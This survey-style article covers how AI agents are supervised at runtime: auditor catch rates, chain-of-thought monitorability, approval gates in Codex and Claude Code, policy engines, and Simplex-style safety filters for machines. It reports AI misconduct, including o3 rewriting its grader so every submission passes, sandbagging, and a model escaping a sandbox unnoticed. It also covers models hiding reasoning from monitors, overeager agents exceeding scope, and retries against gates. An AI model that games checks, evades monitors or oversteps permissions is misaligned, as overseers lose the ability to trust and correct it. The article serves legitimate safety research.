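A catch rate is easier to measure when people have already labelled the records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has transcripts of frontier models attempting programming and research tasks, and human reviewers labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) gave the transcripts to five models to audit: GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested in 2025, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

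The auditors looked for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a better score, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that the strongest auditors caught about 98% of the reward hacking and 71–81% of the sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Some of the cases were easy. Every auditor caught one in which OpenAI's o3 changed the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass, and explained in its reasoning that the official scorer would accept them all. The sandbagging cases were more artificial because researchers typically told a model to do badly and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning. The catch rate might differ for a model that sandbags without being told to.

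Hall and Thompson also tried Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. Different instructions would probably have solved this, but Hall and Thompson wanted to stay close to METR's original wording so that the results would be comparable. If a monitor in real use refuses to assess a session, that session goes unchecked unless the developer has planned for refusals.

The usefulness of a monitor with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate depends on the base rate, the share of sessions that are bad. If 100 of 100,000 sessions are bad, the monitor catches 98 of them but also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless sessions, which is 4,995. Only about 2% of the 5,093 alerts are real. At ten minutes per alert, the review takes about 850 hours, and reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may stop looking carefully.

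The same monitor does much better when misbehaviour is common:

| Bad sessions per 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 100 | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

OpenTools, citing the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At the rates in the table, this ratio implies a base rate of about 3%, which is high for serious misbehaviour in ordinary use.

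If 100 of every 100,000 sessions are bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%, with no drop in the catch rate, for half the alerts to be real. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but also causes the monitor to miss more bad sessions. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested don't seem feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is.

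Estimating how common a behaviour is doesn't require knowing which alerts are real. If *a* is the share of sessions flagged, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the base rate is

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

For example, if the monitor flags 14,300 of 100,000 sessions, with *r* = 98% and *f* = 5%, the base rate is 10%. If the false-alarm rate turns out to be 5.1%, the estimate falls only slightly, to 9.9%.

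This works less well for rare behaviour. If the monitor flags 5,093 of 100,000 sessions, the formula gives a base rate of 0.1% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, but slightly less than zero if it is 5.1%. The auditors are therefore better suited to measuring fairly common problems, such as cheating on benchmarks, than rare ones. For rare problems, people would still need to check a sample of the alerts.

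Developers can also reduce false alarms by adding a second check. Suppose another reviewer examines the 5,093 alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. This leaves about 93 true alerts and 250 false ones, so 27% of the remaining alerts are true. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's. The second check can't recover the two bad sessions that the first monitor missed.

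By October 2026, OpenAI had four automated layers of monitoring, followed by human responders: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Layered monitoring can run checks that need little compute on a large volume of traffic and save the more demanding ones for suspicious cases. An investigative agent can also look for more evidence, which a reviewer with a fixed transcript can't do.

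More investigation doesn't always correct a mistaken judgement. As Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, METR found in August that models analysing other agents' records sometimes adopted those agents' viewpoint and described their conduct too charitably.

### Monitorability

Catch rates depend on the supervised system as well as on the monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well we can tell what it is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. An agent that explains its plans clearly is more monitorable than one that takes the same actions without explanation. The same monitor can therefore provide less protection when a developer releases a new agent.

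In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models can solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write when they do. Both abilities may make written reasoning less informative. Models that predict text better, and models with certain changes to their architecture, reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

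AISI has measured a similar trend in its pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only manage problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

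AISI also tested a monitor that had access only to models' actions. Researchers asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox. In the least protected version, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for a newer model whose developer AISI did not name.

In this deliberately difficult test, AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, and the 45% figure excludes those refusals. If it made an attempt in all the remaining runs, it escaped without an alert in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. This suggests that an action-only monitor works better when a harmful act takes many conspicuous steps, and a well-protected sandbox can make escapes easier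 to detect.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, according to 凤凰网科技, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. AISI says that monitors can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions and trigger safeguards or human review, but that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Models also sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, so a catch rate from a test may not hold in use.

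A developer can worsen the decline in monitorability by training an agent to avoid alerts. The training would reward good behaviour, but it could also reward reasoning that only looks harmless to the monitor. Shlegeris and colleagues recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and OpenAI says its approach to monitoring includes avoiding incentives for agents to hide what they are doing.

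If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors may have to rely more on internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, has changed its priorities. The team is concerned that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

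## Gates that approve or refuse each action

A gate can prevent a deletion that a monitor could only report, but the agent has to wait for each decision. Gates for coding agents therefore check most actions with quick rules and the rest with a reviewing model, and they let the agent continue after a refusal.

### The refuse-and-retry loop

The process usually has five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a command or a web request.
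2. Fixed rules allow or block the clear cases.
3. A reviewing model judges the remaining actions against a policy and the user's request.
4. If the model refuses, the agent receives the reason and looks for another route.
5. After repeated refusals, the software stops the agent or calls a person.

In Anthropic's Claude Code, auto mode lets the agent read and search files without review. The agent can also edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect those edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode ignores the broadest ones. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python", for example, lets an agent run almost any program it can write. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had such a rule.

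When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex adds an instruction to the reviewer's reason. According to OpenAI's documentation, the agent must not pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and must either find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and may refuse it again.

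A refusal can also prompt the agent to supply information the gate needs to judge an action. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive command outputs, so it may be unable to identify the folder a command will delete if the command names the folder only by a variable. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the classifier blocks such a command and that the agent can try again with the exact path written out.

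Retries also give the agent more chances to get a bad action past the gate. If a gate caught each bad attempt independently with 90% probability, at least one of three attempts would get through 27% of the time, and at least one of twenty 88% of the time. Codex interrupts the agent after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user when it reaches its own limit, but in an unattended run no user is there to answer. In March 2026, Claude Code ended unattended runs at that limit. By September, it only blocked the action and let the agent keep working, which saves the rest of the job but allows further attempts.

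### OpenAI's Auto-review

By default, Codex works inside a sandbox and asks the user for approval before acting outside it. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a separate Codex agent instead. The sandbox stays the same, so the main agent gains no new permissions.

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 interruptions instead of 3.

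The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. If all seven refusals were correct and the reviewer caught 90% of bad actions, about one bad action got through.

Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so Trębacz and colleagues measured catch rates on test sets that include artificial cases:

- The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted, for example by sending data out or doing something irreversible.
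- It refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions in material that the agent reads.
- It caught 96.1% of the cases in the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Not all of the other 0.9% were false alarms, since users sometimes approve commands they don't understand.

Auto-review judges only an agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. An agent with a hidden aim could do harm inside the sandbox or make a request that looks harmless, so Trębacz and colleagues do not offer Auto-review as protection against scheming. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user had not approved.

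### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's auto mode does the same job in Claude Code. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Its classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reads the same material again, reasons step by step, and decides whether to keep the block. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

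| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only lift blocks, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. It cut the number of ordinary actions blocked from 850 to 40, while the number of overeager actions missed rose from about 3 to about 9. With 0.4% of harmless actions still blocked, an agent that takes 100 such actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. A false block usually does little harm because the agent can retry.

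In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

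Anthropic also tested what to show the classifier. The classifier missed more of the overeager actions when it also saw the agent's explanations and command outputs than when it saw only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It missed the fewest when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

Apollo Research later tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reported in August that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo shared and a set it withheld. On the withheld set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence of real improvement, because Anthropic could not tune the classifier to attacks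 it had never seen.

Auto mode also bans some actions outright, even if the user asks for them. These mainly involve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do this, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. However, the classifier can fail to recognise a leak, as it did in 5.7% of the artificial cases in March.

### Why the published rates are hard to compare

These miss rates come from different kinds of cases, so they do not show that auto mode's miss rate fell from 17% to 7%, or that Codex, which missed 9.7% of overeager actions, has a better gate than Claude Code. The 17% comes from real sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. OpenAI's overeager cases were artificial, and Apollo built its attacks to find weaknesses. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in a study with 1,053 paid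 testers.

The tests also differ in what they count. MonitoringBench treats a run as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it. If its errors were independent, a gate that catches half of all bad actions would catch 94% of runs that contain four of them. OpenAI's 99.3% for prompt injection covers three kinds of attack, and the figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI considers most of those extra misses too minor to matter.

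A gate may have to apply a rule that the user's request doesn't state. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. Claude Code's gate approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. But for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any earlier command output stated the rule that the agent had broken. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose, and the benchmark permitted it to delete only the user's own.

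When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the gates missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. The original miss rates were therefore high mostly because the requests were unclear. That may not fully explain them, because Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, which should have led it to block such actions even when the request was unclear.

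Codex's reviewer still made errors when the rules were clear. It approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised, usually because the possible damage seemed small or reversible. Yang and colleagues also tested nine models using the same procedure. Adding command outputs cut misses from 9% to 2% when the rules were stated, but brought no overall improvement when they were not. This suggests that withholding outputs, as Anthropic does, increases misses mainly when permissions are clear.

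Including the rules in the requests helped the agents even more. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks this way, none proposed an action outside the permitted scope.

Even testing two products on the same cases may not separate the gate's effect from the model's. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts on each setup. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Anthropic reports that without a gate, the rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore cut successful attacks by about 70%, but the Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, so their classifier had almost nothing to catch.

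### Policies on paths

A policy engine is a program that compares each proposed action with written rules. Unlike a language model, it always gives the same answer to the same input. Companies already use policy engines to control access to data.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing engines don't suit agents. Among other problems, they evaluate one request at a time, keep no record of earlier requests, and can only allow or deny. Suppose an agent may read a customer database and send email. It could leak the database by reading it and then emailing the contents, but an engine with no record of the reading has no basis for refusing the email.

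Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose policies on paths, in which permission depends on everything the agent has done so far. Each policy is a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s\**, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is its path (the steps it has completed), *s\** is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared across the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that considers only the agent's identity and the type of action.

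One policy scores attempts to send data outside the organisation. Each data source has a sensitivity level, and the score is the highest level the agent has read divided by the maximum level. On a scale from 0 to 4, an email to a customer scores 0 if the agent has read only public pages. After the agent opens a level-3 file, the same email scores 0.75. The organisation decides whether that score blocks the email or sends it to a person for approval. The policy engine only has to store the highest level the agent has read, not every step it has taken.

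The engine uses the shared record to detect breaches that involve several agents. A bank, for example, may have to keep information about pending deals away from its traders. If an advisory agent reads about a deal and then hands a task to a trading agent, each may have acted within its own permissions. The engine can detect the breach only if the record includes both agents' actions.

In the version that the company Kyvvu is developing, the scores indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations. Combining policies may also block an action that no single policy would block, because the overall score is 1 − ∏(1 − π). For example, ten policies that each give 0.1 produce a score of 0.65.

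### Deontic policies

An organisation may also want to specify what an agent must do after it receives permission. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) use deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty. Their policies can contain permissions, prohibitions, duties that come with a permission, and dispensations that waive a duty.

In one example, a payments agent is not allowed to make a high-value payment by itself. If the treasury approves the payment, a permission with higher priority overrides the prohibition. Making the payment then creates a duty to file a report with the US financial authorities within 15 days, unless the other party belongs to an exempt class.

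The prototype decides in under 10 milliseconds. It refuses anything that the policy doesn't explicitly permit, and it refuses if the engine fails. Because a gate can't make an agent act, the prototype can't guarantee that the agent carries out duties such as issuing a receipt. It monitors them instead, recording each duty with a deadline and raising an alert if the agent misses it.

### Combining rules and models

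Written rules give certainty about the cases they describe, as long as every action reaches the engine. If no rule covers an action, an engine that allows it by default will let unforeseen dangers through, while one that refuses it by default will block harmless work.

Many rules are also hard to write in a form that a program can check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language. By an automated estimate, 16.6% of them have a matching built-in control, and human labels suggest that the true share is well below that. A permission pattern can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't check what a file contains.

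A model can judge such cases, but developers can only measure how often it is right. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) compared 174 written rules with several language-model judges on 1,119 labelled actions. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% both missed 5.2%, so adding rules to a model helped more than adding another model. These figures count an action as caught if it was escalated to a person, and the test did not include attackers who adapt to the gates.

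The rules did much worse on a set of mainly cloud and infrastructure actions that they did not target, missing 52.9% of the dangerous ones. Yang then added cloud rules, which lowered the rules' own miss rate but caught no more of the dangerous actions that a group of three judges had let through.

*AgentTrust* (2026), which introduced the original rules, reports that adding a judge cut misses from 6.1% to 0.9% on one test set and left the false-alarm rate at 2.1%. The developers had already added rules after seeing cases from that set, so the rules alone would probably miss more on new cases. *Think Before You Act* (2026) divides the work differently. Code checks facts in the records of the agent's tools, and a model answers questions that depend on the conversation.

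Where a rule is written also affects how firm it is. In Claude Code, nobody can override a deny rule in an organisation's managed settings. An organisation can instead add a block to the classifier's instructions, but Anthropic warns that an individual developer can override that block by adding an exception.

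## Safety filters and backup controllers

A supervisor for a moving machine needs a safe command to send in place of any command it rejects, because rejection alone doesn't stop the machine. A car travelling at 20 m/s will cover another two metres in the next tenth of a second whatever the supervisor does. A file, by contrast, stays unchanged when a gate blocks an agent's request to delete it.

In run time assurance, a simple, verified component limits a powerful, unverified one. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022), the limiting component receives the machine's current state and the main controller's proposed command, and it outputs the command that the machine carries out. This output must keep the machine safe and otherwise stay as close as possible to the proposed command. The main controller can be a neural network, conventional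 software or a human pilot, because the method doesn't depend on how that controller works.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of run time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed. It has three parts: a main controller, a backup controller and a decision module. In a self-driving car, the main controller may be a neural network that drives smoothly through traffic, while the backup does something much simpler, such as braking in a straight line. The decision module chooses many times a second which of the two controls the car.

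Engineers verify the backup controller and the decision module, but not the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex main controller doesn't make this verification harder, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the main controller.

The decision module can't wait until the car breaks a rule. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can save it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the rule now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the machine can go on obeying it. In a Simplex design, a machine that starts in the safe set and follows the backup controller never leaves that set. For a car approaching a wall, with gap *d*, speed *v* and braking *b*, the safe set contains every state in which

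*d* ≥ *v*² / (2*b*)

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The main controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds. The switching rule then follows in four steps:

1. Braking from 20 m/s takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m.
2. If the main controller keeps control for one more cycle, the worst it can do is accelerate at 3 m/s² throughout. The car then covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m and reaches 20.3 m/s.
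3. Braking from 20.3 m/s takes 20.3² / 10 = 41.209 m.
4. The car therefore needs 2.015 + 41.209 = 43.224 m.

The backup has to take over once the gap is below about 43.2 m. If the gap is 45 m, the main controller keeps control for another cycle, and the decision module repeats the calculation with the new speed and gap.

A rule that switched to the backup controller at 40 m would fail. At 41 m, the main controller would still be in control and could accelerate, leaving the car 39 m from the wall but needing 41.2 m to stop. The car would hit the wall at almost 5 m/s.

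The decision module can also check the command that the main controller proposes, instead of assuming the worst possible one. If the main controller proposes to brake gently at 1 m/s², the same steps give a threshold of 41.6 m. The backup then intervenes less often, but the decision module has to predict the effect of each command.

### Returning control to the main controller

Suppose the backup takes over at a gap of 43.2 m and brakes for one cycle. The car slows to 19.5 m/s and the gap shrinks to about 41.23 m. The switching threshold at this speed is 41.17 m, so the main controller could regain control at once and accelerate. The backup would then have to brake again a tenth of a second later. Such rapid switching can wear out the machinery and is unpleasant for passengers.

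Hobbs and colleagues call a design "latched" if the backup keeps control until the machine meets a separate release condition. The condition might be a fixed time, a particular position, or a decision by a human operator. Some designs also retrain the main controller after a takeover.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which the backup returns control only when the main controller could act for several cycles without triggering another takeover. If the car needed room for three cycles of full acceleration, the backup would slow it to about 6 m/s before returning control, and for ten cycles, to 0.5 m/s. A wider margin reduces switching, but the car spends longer under a controller that can only brake.

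### Filters that adjust the command

A safety filter can also change the main controller's command just enough to keep the machine safe. It needs a barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, *h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*b*), the distance that would remain after a full stop. With a gap of 50 m at 20 m/s, *h* is 10 m.

In each cycle, the filter solves this optimisation problem:

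minimise ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² over all *u* in *U*, subject to *L*_f *h*(*x*) + *L*_g *h*(*x*) *u* + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

- *u*_des is the command that the main controller proposes, *u* is the command that the machine will carry out, and *U* contains all the commands it can physically carry out. Minimising the squared distance selects the nearest permitted command, so a proposed command that already meets the condition passes unchanged.
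- *L*_f *h*(*x*) is the rate at which *h* changes because of the machine's existing motion in state *x*. For the car this is −*v*, so coasting at 20 m/s uses up 20 m of margin every second.
- *L*_g *h*(*x*) *u* is the effect of the command on that rate. For the car this is −*vu*/*b*, or −4*u* at 20 m/s. Full braking (*u* = −5) adds 20 m per second, which exactly cancels the loss from coasting.
- α(*h*(*x*)) sets how quickly the margin may shrink. It is zero at the edge of the safe set, where *h* must not fall at all, and it grows as *h* grows.

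The constraint is the barrier condition. If α is simply *h* per second, the condition for the car at 20 m/s becomes −20 − 4*u* + *h* ≥ 0, or *u* ≤ (*h* − 20) / 4. If the main controller keeps asking for full acceleration, the filter gives these results:

| Gap at 20 m/s | Margin *h* | Command after filtering | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 m | 32 m | +3 m/s² | Full acceleration, unchanged |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | Constant speed |
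| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | Half braking |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | Full braking |

The Simplex design would let the main controller accelerate until the gap was 43.2 m, then brake as hard as possible. The filter intervenes earlier but more gently. Doubling α would delay the first intervention until the gap was 56 m and make the braking increase more sharply after that.

This method works only if, in every safe state, at least one physically possible command satisfies the barrier condition. The main difficulty is finding a large safe set with this property, which is much harder for machines with many moving parts. One way to avoid this problem is to simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that it stays within the rules and ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill.

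Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use such simulations in a filter called Guardrails, which mixes the main and backup commands instead of solving an optimisation problem:

*u* = (1 − λ) *u*_des + λ *u*_backup, with λ = e^(−β max(0, *h*))

λ is close to 0 far from the edge of the safe set, where the main controller has nearly full control, and reaches 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control. The constant β sets how sharply control shifts. If λ were 0.25 in the car example, a request to accelerate at 3 m/s² and a backup command to brake at 5 m/s² would produce an acceleration of 1 m/s². Blending the commands this way takes less computation, but the result isn't always the closest safe command. Since λ depends on the machine's state and not on the proposed command, the formula can also change a command that was already safe.

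### Shielding for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. It may need to try a dangerous action before it learns to avoid it, which is acceptable in a video game but not in a warehouse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) proposed a shield that stops the agent from breaking a rule written in formal logic, both during and after learning.

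Suppose a warehouse robot must never be in the loading bay while a truck is reversing. The designer writes this rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, and supplies a simplified model of how the robot and trucks can move. An algorithm then works out which actions could lead to a violation that the robot can no longer prevent. These include entering the bay at the wrong moment and entering a one-way corridor that leads to it.

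A shield that acts before the agent chooses gives it a list of safe actions to pick from, such as "left", "right" and "wait". This resembles Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor, which chooses the events to permit next. A shield that acts after the choice lets the agent pick any action and replaces an unsafe one, for example by changing "forward" to "wait". This second type suits an agent that can't accept a list, but the shield has to choose the replacement, which may be a poor one for the task.

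Most shields require the designer to know how likely each action is to go wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. The designer supplies a set of possible probabilities, and the shield uses the worst of them. Suppose the robot has a 1–4% chance of slipping each time it crosses a wet patch, and the designer will accept a 5% chance of a slip over the whole task. The shield must use the 4% figure, so it permits one crossing but not two, because the risk over two would be nearly 8%. If more data narrowed the range to 1–2%, the shield could permit two crossings.

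Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits every policy that is safe in this worst-case sense, and no others. When they combine the shield with methods that learn the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability, because the samples may be misleading.

Unlike a gate, a filter that can issue commands can also enforce rules that require action. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) used a sequence of barrier functions to make simulated robots complete timed tasks throughout learning. The method covers tasks such as recharging periodically or reaching a moving target by a deadline.

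Shields have spread slowly beyond research, partly because they are hard to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies only one available tool, Tempest, that builds shields for environments with random events. The paper also presents software that connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training agents.

### Black-Box Simplex

The original Simplex architecture needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. Proving this can be impractical for a group of fast aircraft, because whether one aircraft's manoeuvre is safe depends on what all the others are doing. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that instead checks each of the backup's plans as the machine runs.

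In each cycle, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup builds a plan that begins with it. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe and ends in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely, the decision module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the last stored plan. The machine starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it stays safe even if both controllers are faulty.

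Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the main controller keeps control throughout if it always proposes commands the system can recover from, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

Researchers tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks for avoiding collisions between two aircraft, which they adapted to larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep them 1,500 feet apart, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

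Black-Box Simplex was also less intrusive in a case where the networks were already safe. Four aircraft stayed at least 5,342 feet apart under the networks alone, but Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, which kept them closer to their intended routes.

### Distributed Simplex

Black-Box Simplex used one decision module for the whole group, which may be impossible if the machines can't share their plans. In Distributed Simplex, each machine has its own main controller, backup and decision module, and uses only its own state and its neighbours' states.

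Whether two robots collide depends on what both of them do. Mehmood and colleagues split each shared barrier condition into two equal halves, one for each robot. If two approaching robots need to brake by a combined 4 m/s², for example, each must brake by at least 2 m/s². The robots don't have to negotiate, but one with a clear path behind it can't take on more of the braking to let a heavily loaded one continue.

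Each decision module also assumes that neighbouring robots may take the worst possible action in the next cycle. If every robot follows these rules and the group starts in a recoverable state, the whole group stays safe, even when some robots use their main controllers and others use their backups. The proof doesn't cover a robot that ignores the rules, and the tests with flocking robots assumed that each could accurately measure its neighbours' positions and speeds.

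### Evidence from flight

The longest service record comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. It supervises human pilots, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that it contains no machine learning, so it isn't an example of one autonomous system controlling another. It is still good evidence about backup controllers, because it works in much the same way whether a human or a machine is flying.

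The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. If this path comes too close to the ground, the system levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS took over around the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

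Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground-collision avoidance system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably an earlier count. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into terrain, and AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The save counts can't confirm that estimate because they leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

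Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test advanced autonomy. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. In five flights, the aircraft completed all 14 planned tests, which covered limits on g-force, altitude and position. In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the filter kept the aircraft between them. According to Singletary and colleagues, these flights were the first to use a barrier-function controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

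The X-62A can fly under AI control, but a human flew it in these tests. A pilot who deliberately tries to break the limits tests the filter hard, though a neural network might produce faster or stranger sequences of commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports testing a filter over a neural-network controller in a simulation of the X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis, describes plans for a real flight with a safety pilot ready to take over.

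### When a filter can be simpler than the system it limits

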